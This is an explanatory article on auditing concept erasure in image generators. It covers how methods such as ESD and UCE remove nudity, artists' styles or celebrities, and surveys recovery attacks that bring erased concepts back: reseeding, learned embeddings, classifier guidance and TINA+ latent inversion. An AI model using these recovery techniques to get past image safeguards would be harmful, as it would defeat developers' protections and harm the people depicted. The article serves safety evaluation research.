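# Using internal features of image generators to audit concept removal and content filters

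## How image generators work and where harmful content is blocked

A text-to-image model is a neural network that turns a written description, the prompt, into a picture. Examples include Stable Diffusion, FLUX and the image generator in ChatGPT. Developers train these models on very large collections of captioned images, mostly from the web. These collections contain pornography, violence, photographs of identifiable people and the work of living artists. Without safeguards, the trained model can produce the same kinds of content on request.

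Concept erasure changes a trained model, or its computation while it runs, so that it stops producing a chosen concept, such as nudity or one painter's style. An edited model that no longer shows the concept may have lost it, or may still be able to produce it under conditions nobody tried, and you can't always tell which by looking at finished pictures. With access to the model's internals, an auditor can also examine its activations (the numbers each layer computes while the model is running) using tools such as sparse autoencoders, which are small networks that rewrite an activation as a sum of a few learned parts.

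### From prompt to picture

Most research on erasure uses Stable Diffusion, a latent diffusion model. Rombach, Blattmann and colleagues introduced this design in *High-Resolution Image Synthesis with Latent Diffusion Models* (2021) to save computation. Most of the bits in a digital image record detail that the eye hardly notices, so they first train an autoencoder. Its encoder $\mathcal{E}$ compresses an image $x$ into a much smaller grid of numbers, the latent $z=\mathcal{E}(x)$, and its decoder $\mathcal{D}$ turns the latent back into almost the same image. The diffusion model then works only on latents.

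The network that does the generating is the denoiser. To train it, developers take the latent $z_0$ of a real image and mix in noise. In the notation of Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Concept Unlearning by Modeling Key Steps of Diffusion Process*,

$$z_t=\sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}\,z_0+\sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}\,\epsilon,$$

where $\epsilon$ is random Gaussian noise and $\bar\alpha_t$ shrinks as the step number $t$ grows, so that at a high $t$ little of the image remains. The denoiser receives the noisy latent, the step number and the caption $c$, and outputs an estimate of the noise, $\epsilon_\theta(z_t,c,t)$. Training adjusts its weights $\theta$ to make the squared error $\|\epsilon-\epsilon_\theta(z_t,c,t)\|_2^2$ small on average. A network that can do this at every noise level can also start from pure noise and work back to a picture.

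When a user types "a painting of a church in the style of Van Gogh", a separate network called a text encoder converts the prompt into a list of vectors called embeddings, one for each word or piece of a word. The encoder also mixes information from other words into each vector, so erasing one word's embedding may not remove its meaning from the prompt. In *MACE*, Lu, Wang and colleagues (2024) replaced the embedding of "puppy" with that of the marker that ends the prompt, and the model still drew a puppy.

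Meanwhile the program fills a latent grid with random noise and hands it to the denoiser, which in Stable Diffusion is a U-Net, a network that shrinks the grid in stages and then expands it again. The prompt steers the U-Net through its cross-attention layers. There, each position in the grid produces a query $q$, and each embedding $c_i$ produces a key $k_i=W_kc_i$ and a value $v_i=W_vc_i$. The layer compares queries with keys and passes on a weighted mixture of the values:

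$$\text{Attention}(Q,K,V)=\text{softmax}\!\left(\frac{QK^T}{\sqrt d}\right)V.$$

Image positions where a building is forming match the key for "church" and take in its value. The text therefore influences the image through the matrices $W_k$ and $W_v$, and several erasure methods change only these two.

At each step the denoiser runs twice, once with the prompt and once with an empty one. Ho and Salimans (2022), in *Classifier-Free Diffusion Guidance*, proposed combining the two predictions as a way to trade variety for quality:

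$$\tilde\epsilon=\epsilon_{\text{empty}}+\alpha\,[\epsilon_{\text{prompt}}-\epsilon_{\text{empty}}].$$

The bracketed term is the difference the prompt makes, and a guidance scale $\alpha$ above 1 amplifies it. The program removes part of the predicted noise and repeats the step, commonly 50 times in this research. Zhang and colleagues describe how early steps set the overall layout and later ones fill in detail, so the outline of the church appears well before the brushwork. The decoder then turns the final latent into pixels in a single pass.

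Newer generators have different architectures. In *Concept Removal for Frontier Image Generative Models*, Kumar, Joly and colleagues (2026) work with Stable Diffusion 3.5 and FLUX, whose denoisers are transformers, and with Infinity, which builds an image from coarse scale to fine without diffusion. They point out that most evaluations of training-based erasure concern U-Nets. That is still largely true. For example, in *What Remains After Concept Erasure?*, an audit by Shi, Wei and colleagues (November 2026), the main experiments used Stable Diffusion 1.4. Much of what researchers know about erasure therefore comes from models several generations old and may not apply unchanged to newer ones.

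### Where the safeguards sit

The earliest place to block harmful content is the training data, but training a model on filtered data takes a lot of compute, and the model can still produce harmful images. Training Stable Diffusion 2.0 on a filtered version of LAION, a dataset of five billion web images, took 150,000 GPU-hours. In *Erasing Concepts from Diffusion Models*, Gandikota, Materzyńska and colleagues (2023) ran 4,703 prompts from a benchmark of inappropriate image requests through several models. A nudity detector flagged 796 images from version 1.4 and 417 from version 2.0, so filtering roughly halved the number. It is also not obvious what to filter. *Capable, Open, and Safe* (2026), Black Forest Labs' account of the safeguards on its FLUX.2 models, describes removing nude and pornographic material generally as well as known abuse imagery, partly because users could otherwise combine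 lawful features into an unlawful image.

Safety fine-tuning is further training, done after the main training, that steers the model away from whole categories of content. Black Forest Labs reports that several rounds of it cut vulnerabilities by 77 to 98 percent compared with earlier versions of the same models, in tests with nearly 4,000 prompts and human labelers. The company also says that the tests could not directly measure how well the protection survives when someone fine-tunes the model again or attaches a LoRA adaptor, a small, separately distributed file of weight changes that specializes a model. This is a large omission for models whose weights anyone can download.

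Concept erasure in the weights also changes a trained model, but it targets named concepts and is meant to leave everything else unchanged. A developer can instead leave the weights alone and suppress the concept at run time. Safe Latent Diffusion, an early method of this kind, adds a term to the guidance formula. According to *Example-Based Spatial Guidance for Training-Free Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models* (2026), it makes an extra prediction for a description of unsafe content and subtracts a scaled version of that prediction, but only where the denoising is heading towards that content. Other run-time methods dampen sparse autoencoder features.

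A prompt filter checks the text before generation begins, and an image filter checks the picture after the decoder produces it. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card* describes both kinds of filter. Language-model checks refuse some requests, and a monitor inspects the text, any uploaded images and the finished output. On test prompts written to provoke sexual images, one of the system's two models, GPT-Image-2.5-Sunburst, produced a safe picture in 10.4 percent of cases, the safeguards blocked 89.1 percent, and a violating picture would have reached the user in 0.52 percent. For hateful content, the proportions were nearly reversed, with 87.7 percent of cases ending in a safe picture. Because these tests measure the whole system and the safeguards blocked most of the sexual cases, readers can learn very little from those results about what sexual content the image model itself can draw.

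Whether a safeguard is inside or outside the model's weights matters most when the weights are public. The first Stable Diffusion release came with an image filter that users could switch off. Tu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Mass Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models with Concept Hierarchy*, object that users can also disable modules that suppress content at run time. Kumar and colleagues address this problem by building their filter into the model. Their method, BLOCK, replaces a layer that passes text information to the image-generating network, so the generator won't work if the filter is removed. Someone with the original model's copy of that layer could presumably still put it back.

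### Two methods of erasing a concept from the weights

ESD, short for Erased Stable Diffusion, is the method that Gandikota and colleagues introduced in *Erasing Concepts from Diffusion Models*, and later work measures itself against it constantly. Write $\theta^*$ for the weights of the original model, $\theta$ for those of the edited model and $c$ for the concept to erase. The aim is to make an image less probable the more it looks like $c$:

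$$P_\theta(x)\propto\frac{P_{\theta^*}(x)}{P_{\theta^*}(c\mid x)^{\eta}},$$

with $\eta$ setting the strength. Bayes' rule gives $P(c\mid x)=P(x\mid c)P(c)/P(x)$. Taking logarithms and differentiating with respect to $x$ removes the constant $P(c)$ and leaves

$$\nabla\log P_{\theta^*}(x)-\eta\,[\nabla\log P_{\theta^*}(x\mid c)-\nabla\log P_{\theta^*}(x)].$$

In a diffusion model the noise prediction plays the part of each of these gradients, up to scale. That yields a training target for the edited model:

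$$\epsilon_{\text{target}}=\epsilon^*_{\text{empty}}-\eta\,[\epsilon^*_{\text{concept}}-\epsilon^*_{\text{empty}}].$$

The stars mark noise predictions by the original model, one for the concept's name and one for an empty prompt. The bracketed term is the one from the guidance formula with its sign reversed. Training needs no photographs or paintings, because the model being edited generates partly denoised images for "Van Gogh" itself. A frozen copy of the original model predicts the noise in these images with and without the name, and the combined predictions become the edited model's training target. At generation time, guidance then amplifies a push away from Van Gogh instead of towards him.

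The effect of ESD also depends on which weights are trained. ESD-x trains only the cross-attention layers, and it removes an artist's style when the prompt names the artist, with little effect on other painters. ESD-u trains the rest of the U-Net and weakens the concept whether or not the prompt names it. This suits nudity, but erasing Van Gogh this way also removes some of his style from images in other artists' styles. Raising the erasure strength $\eta$ from 1 to 10 increased the share of nudity erased from 83 to 92 percent, but the loss of accuracy on ordinary objects grew from 7 to 34 percent. Some concepts are also harder to erase than others. Erasing "French horn" with ESD-u reduced a classifier's recognition rate for that object from 99.6 to 0.4 percent. For "church", the rate fell only from 73.8 to 54.2 percent, and in some pictures the edit had removed the crosses but left the building.

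Unified Concept Editing, or UCE, involves no training at all. Gandikota, Orgad and colleagues (2023), in *Unified Concept Editing in Diffusion Models*, treat $W_k$ and $W_v$ as lookup tables from embeddings to outputs and compute new entries. Let the columns of a matrix $E$ be the embeddings of the concepts to edit, the columns of $V$ their intended new outputs, and the columns of $P$ the embeddings of concepts to preserve. The new matrix $W$ minimizes

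$$\|WE-V\|_F^2+\|WP-W^{\text{old}}P\|_F^2,$$

where $\|\cdot\|_F^2$ adds up the squares of all the entries. The first term gives each edited concept its new output, and the second keeps the old outputs for everything on the preserve list. To erase Van Gogh, one sets the matching column of $V$ to $W^{\text{old}}c_*$, with $c_*$ the embedding of something generic such as "art"; for nudity the paper uses the embedding of an empty prompt. Since this is a least-squares problem, setting the derivative to zero gives the answer directly:

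$$W=\big(VE^T+W^{\text{old}}PP^T\big)\big(EE^T+PP^T\big)^{-1}.$$

The second factor has an inverse only if the listed embeddings span the whole space, and *Empty SPACE* (2026) restates UCE with an extra term that guarantees an inverse. The edit takes less than a minute. It removed 100 artists at once with little loss of image quality, but when it removed 500, the model largely stopped following its prompts.

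UCE leaves every layer of the denoiser outside those two matrices unchanged, including whatever turns a value vector into swirling brushstrokes. If some other embedding $c'$ satisfies $Wc'\approx W^{\text{old}}c$, where $c$ is the old embedding of "Van Gogh", the denoiser receives nearly the same signal as before and produces the old style. RECE, introduced in *Reliable and Efficient Concept Erasure of Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (Gong, Chen and colleagues, 2024), addresses this by repeatedly calculating embeddings that bring the concept back and erasing those as well. The whole process takes about three seconds.

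Four more methods come up often. MACE first edits cross-attention so that the words around the target no longer carry information about it, then trains one LoRA module per concept and merges up to 100 of them into the model. STEREO searches for prompts that still produce the concept and fine-tunes the model against them. Gradient ascent reverses the usual training update to make the concept less likely. The task-vector method in *Robust Concept Erasure Using Task Vectors* (Pham, Marshall and colleagues, 2024) fine-tunes a copy of the model to produce the concept, then subtracts a multiple of the resulting weight change from the original model.

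### What the usual evaluation measures

Researchers normally judge an edited model by its pictures. They give it prompts that name the erased concept and run a concept detector on the output. For nudity the detector is often NudeNet, and for objects a standard image classifier. They also use the CLIP score, which measures how well a picture fits a text using a network trained to match images with captions. Pictures from the edited model should score low against the erased concept's name, and pictures made from unrelated prompts should score high against those prompts. FID measures general image quality by comparing statistics of generated images with those of real photographs, and lower is better. Removal of an artistic style is harder to judge automatically, and Gandikota and colleagues asked 13 people whether images looked like the work of an artist erased with ESD.

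Quality measures are needed because a broken model can also pass a concept detector. When Zhang and colleagues trained ESD on only the first 70 percent of denoising steps, measured erasure improved slightly, from 88.2 to 90.4 percent, but FID rose from 15.4 to 69.7, which means image quality got much worse. Erasure can also damage concepts close to the target, which tests on unrelated prompts miss. Tu and colleagues found that as they erased more celebrities, the model got worse at drawing people.

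On these measures nearly every method looks successful. Lu, Kriplani and colleagues (2025), in *When Are Concepts Erased From Diffusion Models?*, applied seven of them to ten objects and three art styles in an older Stable Diffusion model, with these average results:

| Method | Erased concept recognized, ordinary prompts | Unrelated concepts recognized |
|---|---|---|
| UCE | 4.4% | 75.0% |
| RECE | 4.0% | 71.7% |
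| ESD-x | 3.6% | 71.3% |
| ESD-u | 1.0% | 70.4% |
| Task vector | 2.2% | 60.4% |
| STEREO | 0.0% | 52.8% |
| Gradient ascent | 0.6% | 52.2% |

UCE does the least damage of the methods in the table and still removes the concept from more than 95 percent of pictures, so a developer going by the table alone would probably choose it. Whether that is a good choice depends on whether the model has lost the concept or has only stopped connecting the word to it, which the table does not measure. *When Are Concepts Erased From Diffusion Models?* illustrates the problem with random strings of letters, from which a diffusion model still produces a coherent picture. In either case, then, the model would respond to "image of a dog" with a coherent picture that has no dog in it.

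A comparison in *BARRIER* (2026) shows that methods with nearly equal scores on standard measures can differ widely in how easily the erased concept is recovered. Two hardened methods, AdvUnlearn and STEREO, each left nudity in 1.05 percent of pictures under ordinary prompts, and their FID values were almost identical (15.84 and 15.70). Both then faced a recovery test, which tries to make an edited model produce the erased concept, in this case by learning a new input embedding for it. The recovery rate, the share of test images in which a detector finds the concept, was 66.31 percent for AdvUnlearn and 4.21 percent for STEREO.

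### Suppression, deletion and four claims

A concept is suppressed if it no longer appears in outputs but the model can still represent or produce it, and deleted if the model no longer has what it needs to do either. Lu and colleagues draw a related distinction between guidance-based avoidance, which steers generation away from a concept, and destruction-based removal, which makes the concept itself improbable. They classify UCE and both forms of ESD as avoidance and gradient ascent as destruction, but acknowledge that several methods fit neither category well. Destruction tends to do more damage elsewhere in the model, which fits the last column of the table.

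What a developer can honestly say about an edited model depends on which tests someone ran. There are four claims to choose from, in increasing order of strength:

1. The concept is absent under ordinary prompts.
2. The concept is also not recoverable through a stated set of inputs, such as optimized prompts, learned embeddings or chosen starting latents.
3. Nor is it recoverable through stated changes inside the model, such as added activations, or through a stated amount of further training.
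4. The concept is deleted.

The standard evaluation supports only the claim that a concept is absent under ordinary prompts. Pham and colleagues formalize this evaluation as conditional safety, $\max_{p\in C}P(G(p)\in U)$, the highest probability that the model $G$ produces an image in the unsafe set $U$ for any prompt $p$ in a fixed list $C$. A low value guarantees nothing about prompts outside the list. They would prefer a criterion that covers every prompt up to a given complexity, but they could compute one only for a toy model that draws handwritten digits from an eight-dimensional "prompt". Even there, trying $L$ values in each dimension requires $L^8$ prompts. An exhaustive search is infeasible for a real text encoder, so any claim about inputs has to state which inputs the tester searched and how thoroughly.

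Whether an audit finds an erased concept can depend on which inputs it tries. *M-ErasureBench* (2025) starts generation from latents that already contain the concept and uses an empty prompt. The concept came back in more than 92 percent of cases for every erasure method tested, and a tester who searched only over text would have missed this.

Testing claims about internal changes and further training requires the weights, which is one reason such claims are rarer. They matter for any model that people can download, because a user who has the weights can do everything the tester can. The original ESD paper stated that its erasure "cannot be circumvented even if a user has access to model weights", but its experiments measured images generated from given prompts. Lu and colleagues later recovered erased concepts from ESD models by optimizing the input alone.

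No test of this kind can show that a concept was deleted, because a different attempt might succeed where one failed. Shi and colleagues add activation patterns from the original model to the edited one, and they say that a null result holds only for the pattern and strength they tried. A successful recovery shows that the concept can be recovered by that route, but it disproves deletion only if the concept came from the edited model and not from information the test added.

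## Erased concepts return when the input changes

Changing the input is often enough to bring back an erased concept, even if the edited model's weights stay the same. The change can be as small as a new random seed or as large as a complete picture of the concept. The more of the concept the input contains, the harder it is to tell whether the model or the tester supplied it.

From 2023 on, researchers wrote programs that search for prompts or embeddings that bring back erased concepts, and developers responded with hardened erasure methods such as AdvUnlearn and STEREO. But with many edited models, a plain description of the concept is enough to bring it back. An edit aimed at the word "dog" can easily miss a sentence that never uses it. When Wei, Nakashima and Garcia (2025) replaced concept names with descriptions, a prompt about a loyal companion with a wagging tail brought back dogs,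 and one about black canvas high-tops with a star emblem brought back Converse shoes.

### The same prompt with different noise

Benchmarks usually fix the seed that produces the starting noise so that others can repeat the result. In *Weeding Out Bad Seeds*, Komaei Koma, Kasaei and colleagues (2026) measured how much results depend on the seed. They ran 200 prompts from a nudity benchmark, each with the benchmark's own seed and then with 20 random seeds. An image counted as a failure if a nudity detector scored it above 0.5. For the prompts that had passed under the benchmark's seed, they also measured how often nudity appeared when only the noise changed.

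| Model | Failures, benchmark seed | Failures, 20 seeds | Failures under new seeds among prompts that had passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original Stable Diffusion 1.4 | 84.5% | 85.2% | 70% |
| Forget-Me-Not | 76.0% | 81.1% | 55% |
| UCE | 35.5% | 33.5% | 25% |
| MACE | 30.5% | 30.9% | 22% |
| ESD | 14.0% | 12.8% | 7% |
| SalUn | 2.0% | 2.2% | 1% |

(Forget-Me-Not weakens the cross-attention to a concept, and SalUn retrains only the weights that influence the concept most.)

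Komaei Koma and colleagues call the effect in the last column probabilistic forgetting and describe a model that passes on one seed as a safety illusion. The other two columns show that ESD fails about as often under 20 seeds as under one, so the benchmark's seed gave a fair estimate of the overall failure rate and was misleading only about individual prompts. The original model, with nothing erased, shows the same effect in an extreme form. It drew no nudity for 31 of the 200 prompts the first time, but with new seeds nudity appeared in 70 percent of the images.

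Each prompt has a failure rate, which one image can't measure. If a prompt fails in 7 percent of images, a single image will probably be clean, but the chance of at least one failure in 20 images is about 77 percent. Even if all 20 images are clean, the test only rules out failure rates above roughly 14 percent, at 95 percent confidence.

These failures are strong evidence that the concept was not deleted. The prompt and noise are ordinary, and the tester adds no picture, classifier or learned embedding, so the nudity must have come from the edited model. Komaei Koma and colleagues trace the problem to training. Erasure methods draw their training noise at random, but only some of it produces the concept, so many updates go to cases that were already safe. When the researchers gave more weight to noise that still produced the concept, as judged by a classifier, failures under new seeds fell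 from 7 to 2 percent for ESD and from 25 to 10 percent for EAP, another fine-tuning method. They don't claim that the concept is gone in the worst case. SalUn does better than either without the change, but its pictures are clearly worse, with an FID of 23.0 against 17.8 for the original model.

### Avoidance and destruction

Changing the seed can show that a concept is still there, but it reveals little about how the edit keeps it out of most pictures. Lu and colleagues try to explain this by distinguishing avoidance from destruction. Avoidance changes the bracketed term in the guidance formula, which is the difference the prompt makes. The word "church" no longer steers the picture towards churches, but the probabilities the model gives to pictures without a prompt, which the empty-prompt prediction reflects, stay much the same. Destruction lowers the probability of churches with or without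 a prompt. The word may still steer the picture towards churches, but the model can't complete one.

If an edit works by avoidance, any input that starts a picture towards a church without relying on the word should bring churches back. Such inputs should fail if the edit destroyed the concept. In that case the prompt would still steer in the old direction, so the model should tend to produce the same nearby substitute each time.

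Lu and colleagues studied the images that replace an erased concept. They edited models at increasing strengths and used CLIP's image encoder to compare the resulting images with the original model's. With gradient ascent and task vectors, the images moved steadily away from the concept as the strength grew and often settled on one consistent replacement. Both forms of ESD produced more varied images, and each increase in strength changed them less. These results roughly match the predictions of the two models of erasure, though Lu and colleagues concede that avoidance can also produce a consistent substitute.

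### Five tests on seven methods

The rest of Lu and colleagues' tests change the model's input. They cover the same seven erasure methods as the ordinary-prompt results, applied to Stable Diffusion 1.4. The erased concepts are objects such as church and tench (a fish) and the styles of Van Gogh, Picasso and Andy Warhol. Lu and colleagues generated more than 100,000 images in all.

In the optimized-text test, the tester trains a new input embedding until the edited model reproduces pictures of the concept. In the half-finished test, the original model runs the first tenth of the denoising steps and the edited model runs the rest. The noise test keeps the ordinary prompt but adds extra random noise at every step. In the classifier-guidance test, the tester trains a small classifier to recognize the concept in partly denoised latents, then shifts the latent at each step to raise the classifier's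 score. In the masked-image test, the edited model fills in the missing middle of a picture of the concept.

The recovery rates below are averaged over the concepts and come from a third-party summary of the published paper by Lu and colleagues. The columns for learned embeddings and added noise also match the preprint.

| Method | Learned embedding | Half-finished image | Added noise | Classifier guidance | Guidance and noise | Masked image |
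|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UCE | 71.2% | 42.7% | 21.9% | 45.6% | 75.6% | 69.1% |
| ESD-x | 65.9% | 37.8% | 30.7% | 47.8% | 73.3% | 69.1% |
| RECE | 58.2% | 36.5% | 13.0% | 33.3% | 36.7% | 68.2% |
| Task vector | 6.2% | 2.4% | 11.0% | 30.2% | 35.1% | 66.8% |
| STEREO | 6.3% | 3.2% | 1.1% | 5.8% | 20.3% | 63.8% |
| Gradient ascent | 0.6% | 1.1% | 2.7% | 3.7% | 4.1% | 61.7% |

UCE produces the erased concept in only 4.4 percent of pictures with ordinary prompts, but in 71.2 percent with a learned embedding. One would expect such a gap from a method that rewrites two matrices and leaves the rest of the denoiser alone. ESD-u, the seventh method, falls in between at 31.8 percent. RECE is more surprising, because its developers designed it to find and erase the embeddings that bring a concept back. Its result also depends heavily on the kind of search. When Lu and colleagues searched over actual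 words instead of freely adjustable vectors, they recovered RECE's concepts only 7.2 percent of the time, so an auditor who used only that search would have called RECE robust.

Gradient ascent and STEREO do best on most of these tests, but they also do the most harm to unrelated concepts (52 to 53 percent still recognizable, against 75 for UCE). Some of their apparent success at erasing churches could therefore come from drawing everything worse. But that much general damage would lower UCE's 71.2 percent by only roughly a third. It can't explain gradient ascent's 0.6 percent, so gradient ascent must have done something more specific to the erased concepts.

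The task-vector method resembles gradient ascent in the first two columns, but under classifier guidance its concepts come back almost as often as RECE's. STEREO's return rate rises from 5.8 to 20.3 percent when the tester combines guidance with noise. These results are good reasons not to treat the division between avoidance and destruction as absolute.

### How much of the concept the tester supplies

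The five tests differ considerably in how much information about the concept they give the model. Added noise contains no information about churches, and although the prompt still includes the word, the edited model is supposed to have stopped following it. The rate of 22 to 31 percent for UCE and both forms of ESD is therefore good evidence that those models can still draw churches. In some cases, adding noise recovered churches that neither kind of text search could.

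Much of this effect occurs without unusual amounts of noise. The near-zero rates come from a sampler that is deterministic once the starting noise is fixed. With a standard sampler that adds a moderate amount of fresh noise at each step, the rates were 13.0 percent for ESD-u, 16.9 percent for UCE and 20.4 percent for ESD-x. Extra noise raised ESD-u's rate to 27.7 percent but UCE's only to 21.9 percent. Users often choose between such samplers, so an audit that reports a single sampler has the same weakness as one that reports a single seed.

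Lu and colleagues also sketch a mathematical argument for why noise should bring back an erased concept. Noise at every step lets the generation reach latents that a deterministic run would never visit, and if some of those latents still lead towards the concept, the probability of producing it is above zero. The argument assumes that traces of the concept remain in the edited model, so it can't establish that they do. It also doesn't estimate the probability, so the evidence has to come from the measured rates.

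A half-finished image contains much more. Because the original model performs the early steps that set the layout, the edited model may receive something already shaped like a church and only have to fill in stonework. Restoration tests have a similar problem because they copy internal values from the original model. The results here provide a partial check. All the edited models received the same kind of start, but those edited with gradient ascent, STEREO and the task-vector method produced recognizable examples of the concept only 1 to 3 percent of the time. The original model's contribution is evidently not enough by itself, so UCE's 42.7 percent must be partly due to what UCE failed to remove.

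The same reasoning applies to classifier guidance. The classifier's gradients carry some of what it has learned about how churches look, but they had little effect on the gradient-ascent models (3.7 percent). The test also used 24 guidance strengths for each model, so some of the higher rates may reflect the number of attempts.

The check fails for masked images. Every method in the table scores between 61.7 and 69.1 percent, including gradient ascent, whose concepts hardly ever return in any other column. The scores may be high because the unmasked part of the image still shows the concept. If the middle of a photograph of a church is cut out, the spire, roofline and churchyard may all remain around the edge, and a classifier that looks at the whole picture can recognize the church from these, whatever the model put in the hole. A denoiser can also continue a wall or a row of windows inwards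 without representing what building they belong to. This explanation is simpler than that of Lu and colleagues, who take high scores here as a sign of remaining knowledge and point to the task-vector method, which resists optimized text but still completes pictures of erased concepts.

Two simple measurements would make the scores easier to interpret. Researchers could run the classifier on the masked picture before any model fills it, which would give the rate that the surroundings alone produce. They could also score only the filled region. Until someone reports such figures, a masked-image score in the sixties is weak evidence about any of these methods.

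### Working backwards from a picture

At most, a tester can supply a whole picture of the concept. In *Memories of Forgotten Concepts*, Rusanovsky, Malnick and colleagues (2025) took pictures of erased concepts and found starting latents from which edited models regenerated the pictures in high quality. Komaei Koma and colleagues describe those latents as about as likely as ordinary samples.

In *TINA+*, Xiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested whether an edited model can still turn some starting noise into an image of the erased concept without any text prompt. It should be able to if erasure only cuts the connection between word and image. The test requires the edited model's weights and a set of pictures showing the concept, which Xiang and colleagues generated with the original Stable Diffusion 1.4.

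The method relies on DDIM, a deterministic way of running the denoiser in which the same starting noise and prompt always give the same picture. In principle one can run it in reverse, from the picture's latent $z_0$ back to the noise. Two neighbouring latents on the path satisfy

$$z_t=C_1(t)\,z_{t-1}+C_2(t)\,\epsilon_\theta(z_t,t,\varnothing),$$

where the noise schedule fixes the numbers $C_1$ and $C_2$, and $\varnothing$ is the empty prompt. The trouble is that $z_t$ appears on both sides. Standard inversion gets around this by feeding the denoiser the previous latent, $z_{t-1}$, in place of the unknown one. Each step then adds a small error, and with an empty prompt the errors build up until the regenerated picture no longer matches. Xiang and colleagues adjust $z_t$ at each step until both sides agree. Once they reach the starting noise, they generate from it with the same edited model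 and an empty prompt, and a concept detector judges the result.

They applied the test to twelve erasure methods, testing each only on the kinds of concept it was meant to erase. The table compares TINA+ with the best result from any of five text-based prompt searches. The difference is largest for hardened methods.

| Erased concept | AdvUnlearn, best text search | AdvUnlearn, TINA+ | STEREO, best text search | STEREO, TINA+ |
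|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nudity | 23.2% | 92.4% | 25.4% | 97.5% |
| Van Gogh's style | 2% | 68% | 0% | 46% |
| Church | 8% | 92% | 10% | 78% |
| Parachute | 16% | 88% | 6% | 80% |
| Tench | 8% | 80% | 2% | 66% |

After STEREO erased three celebrities, every text search scored zero, but TINA+ recovered Taylor Swift in 94 percent of cases, Adam Lambert in 64 percent and Elon Musk in 46 percent. TINA+ also recovered an erased concept from PixArt, whose denoiser is a transformer rather than a U-Net. After Xiang and colleagues used ESD to erase parachutes from PixArt, ordinary prompts produced none, but TINA+ brought them back in 42 of 50 attempts.

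Xiang and colleagues conclude that current methods often hide a concept by cutting its links to text and leave the visual knowledge in place. Their results are consistent with that, but the recovery rate for churches varies little across eight methods, from 78 to 94 percent, whereas the best prompt search ranged from 4 to 98 percent on the same models. All eight methods may leave churches almost untouched. The input could also already contain the answer, which is probably why the masked-image scores were uniform too. In TINA+, the starting noise has as many numbers as the latent picture it was computed from, so it could encode the entire picture.

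### False recoveries from an untrained network

Xiang and colleagues found that this worry was justified. They ran the inversion on an untrained U-Net with random weights. Standard inversion still "recovered" Van Gogh's style in 48 percent of attempts and Taylor Swift in 86 percent. The more accurate inversion in TINA, their earlier version of the method, presented at CVPR 2026, made these false alarms slightly more common, at 60 and 88 percent.

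A simple case suggests how an untrained network can do this. Suppose its noise prediction is close to zero everywhere. The relation between neighbouring latents then reduces to $z_t=C_1(t)\,z_{t-1}$. Because $C_1(t)=\sqrt{\bar\alpha_t/\bar\alpha_{t-1}}$, multiplying the steps together gives $z_t=\sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}\,z_0$. The "starting noise" is therefore the original picture scaled down almost to zero, and generation scales it back up without any contribution from the network.

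A latent like that is much too small. Xiang and colleagues use this to detect the problem, through a quantity they call latent energy, the sum of the squares of all the numbers in the latent. Properly noised latents are a mixture $z_t=\sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}\,z_0+\sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}\,\epsilon$. Squaring this gives a picture term, a noise term and a cross term that averages to zero. Since the squares of $D$ standard random numbers add up to $D$ on average, the expected energy is

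$$m_t=\bar\alpha_t\|z_0\|_2^2+(1-\bar\alpha_t)D.$$

The faded copy has only the first of these two terms. As $t$ grows, its energy shrinks towards zero when it should rise towards $D$. Xiang and colleagues saw the same pattern in the random U-Net, where the energy moved opposite to the expected direction. In the original Stable Diffusion, the energy followed the expected curve reasonably well.

To turn this into a constraint, they also work out the variance of the energy,

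$$v_t=2(1-\bar\alpha_t)^2D+4\bar\alpha_t(1-\bar\alpha_t)\|z_0\|_2^2,$$

and express the deviation in standard units, $r_t=(\|z_t\|_2^2-m_t)/\sqrt{v_t}$. The inversion then has to keep a second quantity small besides the mismatch between the two sides of the DDIM relation, namely

$$\max(0,\,-r_t-\tau)^2.$$

This penalty is zero unless the energy falls more than a tolerance $\tau$ below what it should be. Energy that is too high is not penalized, because the false recoveries never had it. TINA+ also skips the first few inversion steps, where there is too little noise for the energy score to be reliable, and starts from a copy of the picture with the right amount of random noise added.

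On the random U-Net, changing the starting point alone reduced false recoveries to 28 percent for Van Gogh and 60 percent for Taylor Swift. Adding the energy penalty reduced both to zero in 50 attempts each. The penalty stayed inactive on the original Stable Diffusion in the Van Gogh test, so it doesn't seem to interfere with inversions that were already sound.

The control experiment therefore supports the limited claim that TINA+ no longer gives false alarms of the faded-copy kind. That was worth establishing, and few recovery tests include a negative control. But the experiment doesn't show that the remaining recoveries reflect knowledge of the erased concept.

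Xiang and colleagues justify penalizing low energy by pointing to the random U-Net's energy collapse, then test the penalty on a random U-Net, so it was almost certain to succeed. The constraint also applies to only one number per step, the overall size of the latent. A latent can have the right size and still encode a particular picture in the arrangement of its values. Xiang and colleagues themselves call the constraint a weak form of consistency.

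The larger problem is that the control is a random network, which differs from an edited model in nearly every respect. The edited model has learned edges, fabrics, skin, water and thousands of objects, which may be enough to reproduce a given picture of a tench without any knowledge of tench. In the ideal case of very small steps, DDIM with a trained denoiser is fully reversible, so every latent picture has some starting noise that leads to it, including pictures of things the model never learned. Finding such noise is therefore weak evidence that the model still knows the concept, unless a random draw would plausibly produce that noise. Plausible noise must have an energy typical of random draws, but this is a lenient test because implausible noise can pass it too.

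A better control would be a model trained normally on data with every picture of a tench removed. If TINA+ rarely recovered tench from that model, the 66 percent for STEREO would be strong evidence that the concept survived erasure. If it recovered tench just as often, the 66 percent would measure how well diffusion models copy images. Training such a model takes a lot of compute, but an easier control is to run TINA+ on an ordinary model with pictures of something that did not exist when its training data was collected. The experiments in *TINA+* include neither control.

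Xiang and colleagues offer one piece of evidence from inside the network. For each of four objects erased with ESD, they fed 50 of the computed starting noises to the edited model and recorded activations from the middle of the U-Net. In two-dimensional plots, the noises showed little grouping by object, but the activations formed four separate clusters. They interpret this as a sign that the noise activates leftover representations of the erased concept. However, each object's noises went through a different model, the one from which ESD had erased that object, and four models with different weights could produce four clusters whatever the noise contained. Running all 200 noises through a single model would distinguish between the two explanations.

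## Safety fine-tuning and what further training brings back

Safety fine-tuning covers whole categories of content, so developers need a way to score any picture and a way to train the model on those scores. Reinforcement learning provides the training method. The model generates pictures, a program scores them, and training makes the model more likely to produce pictures that score highly.

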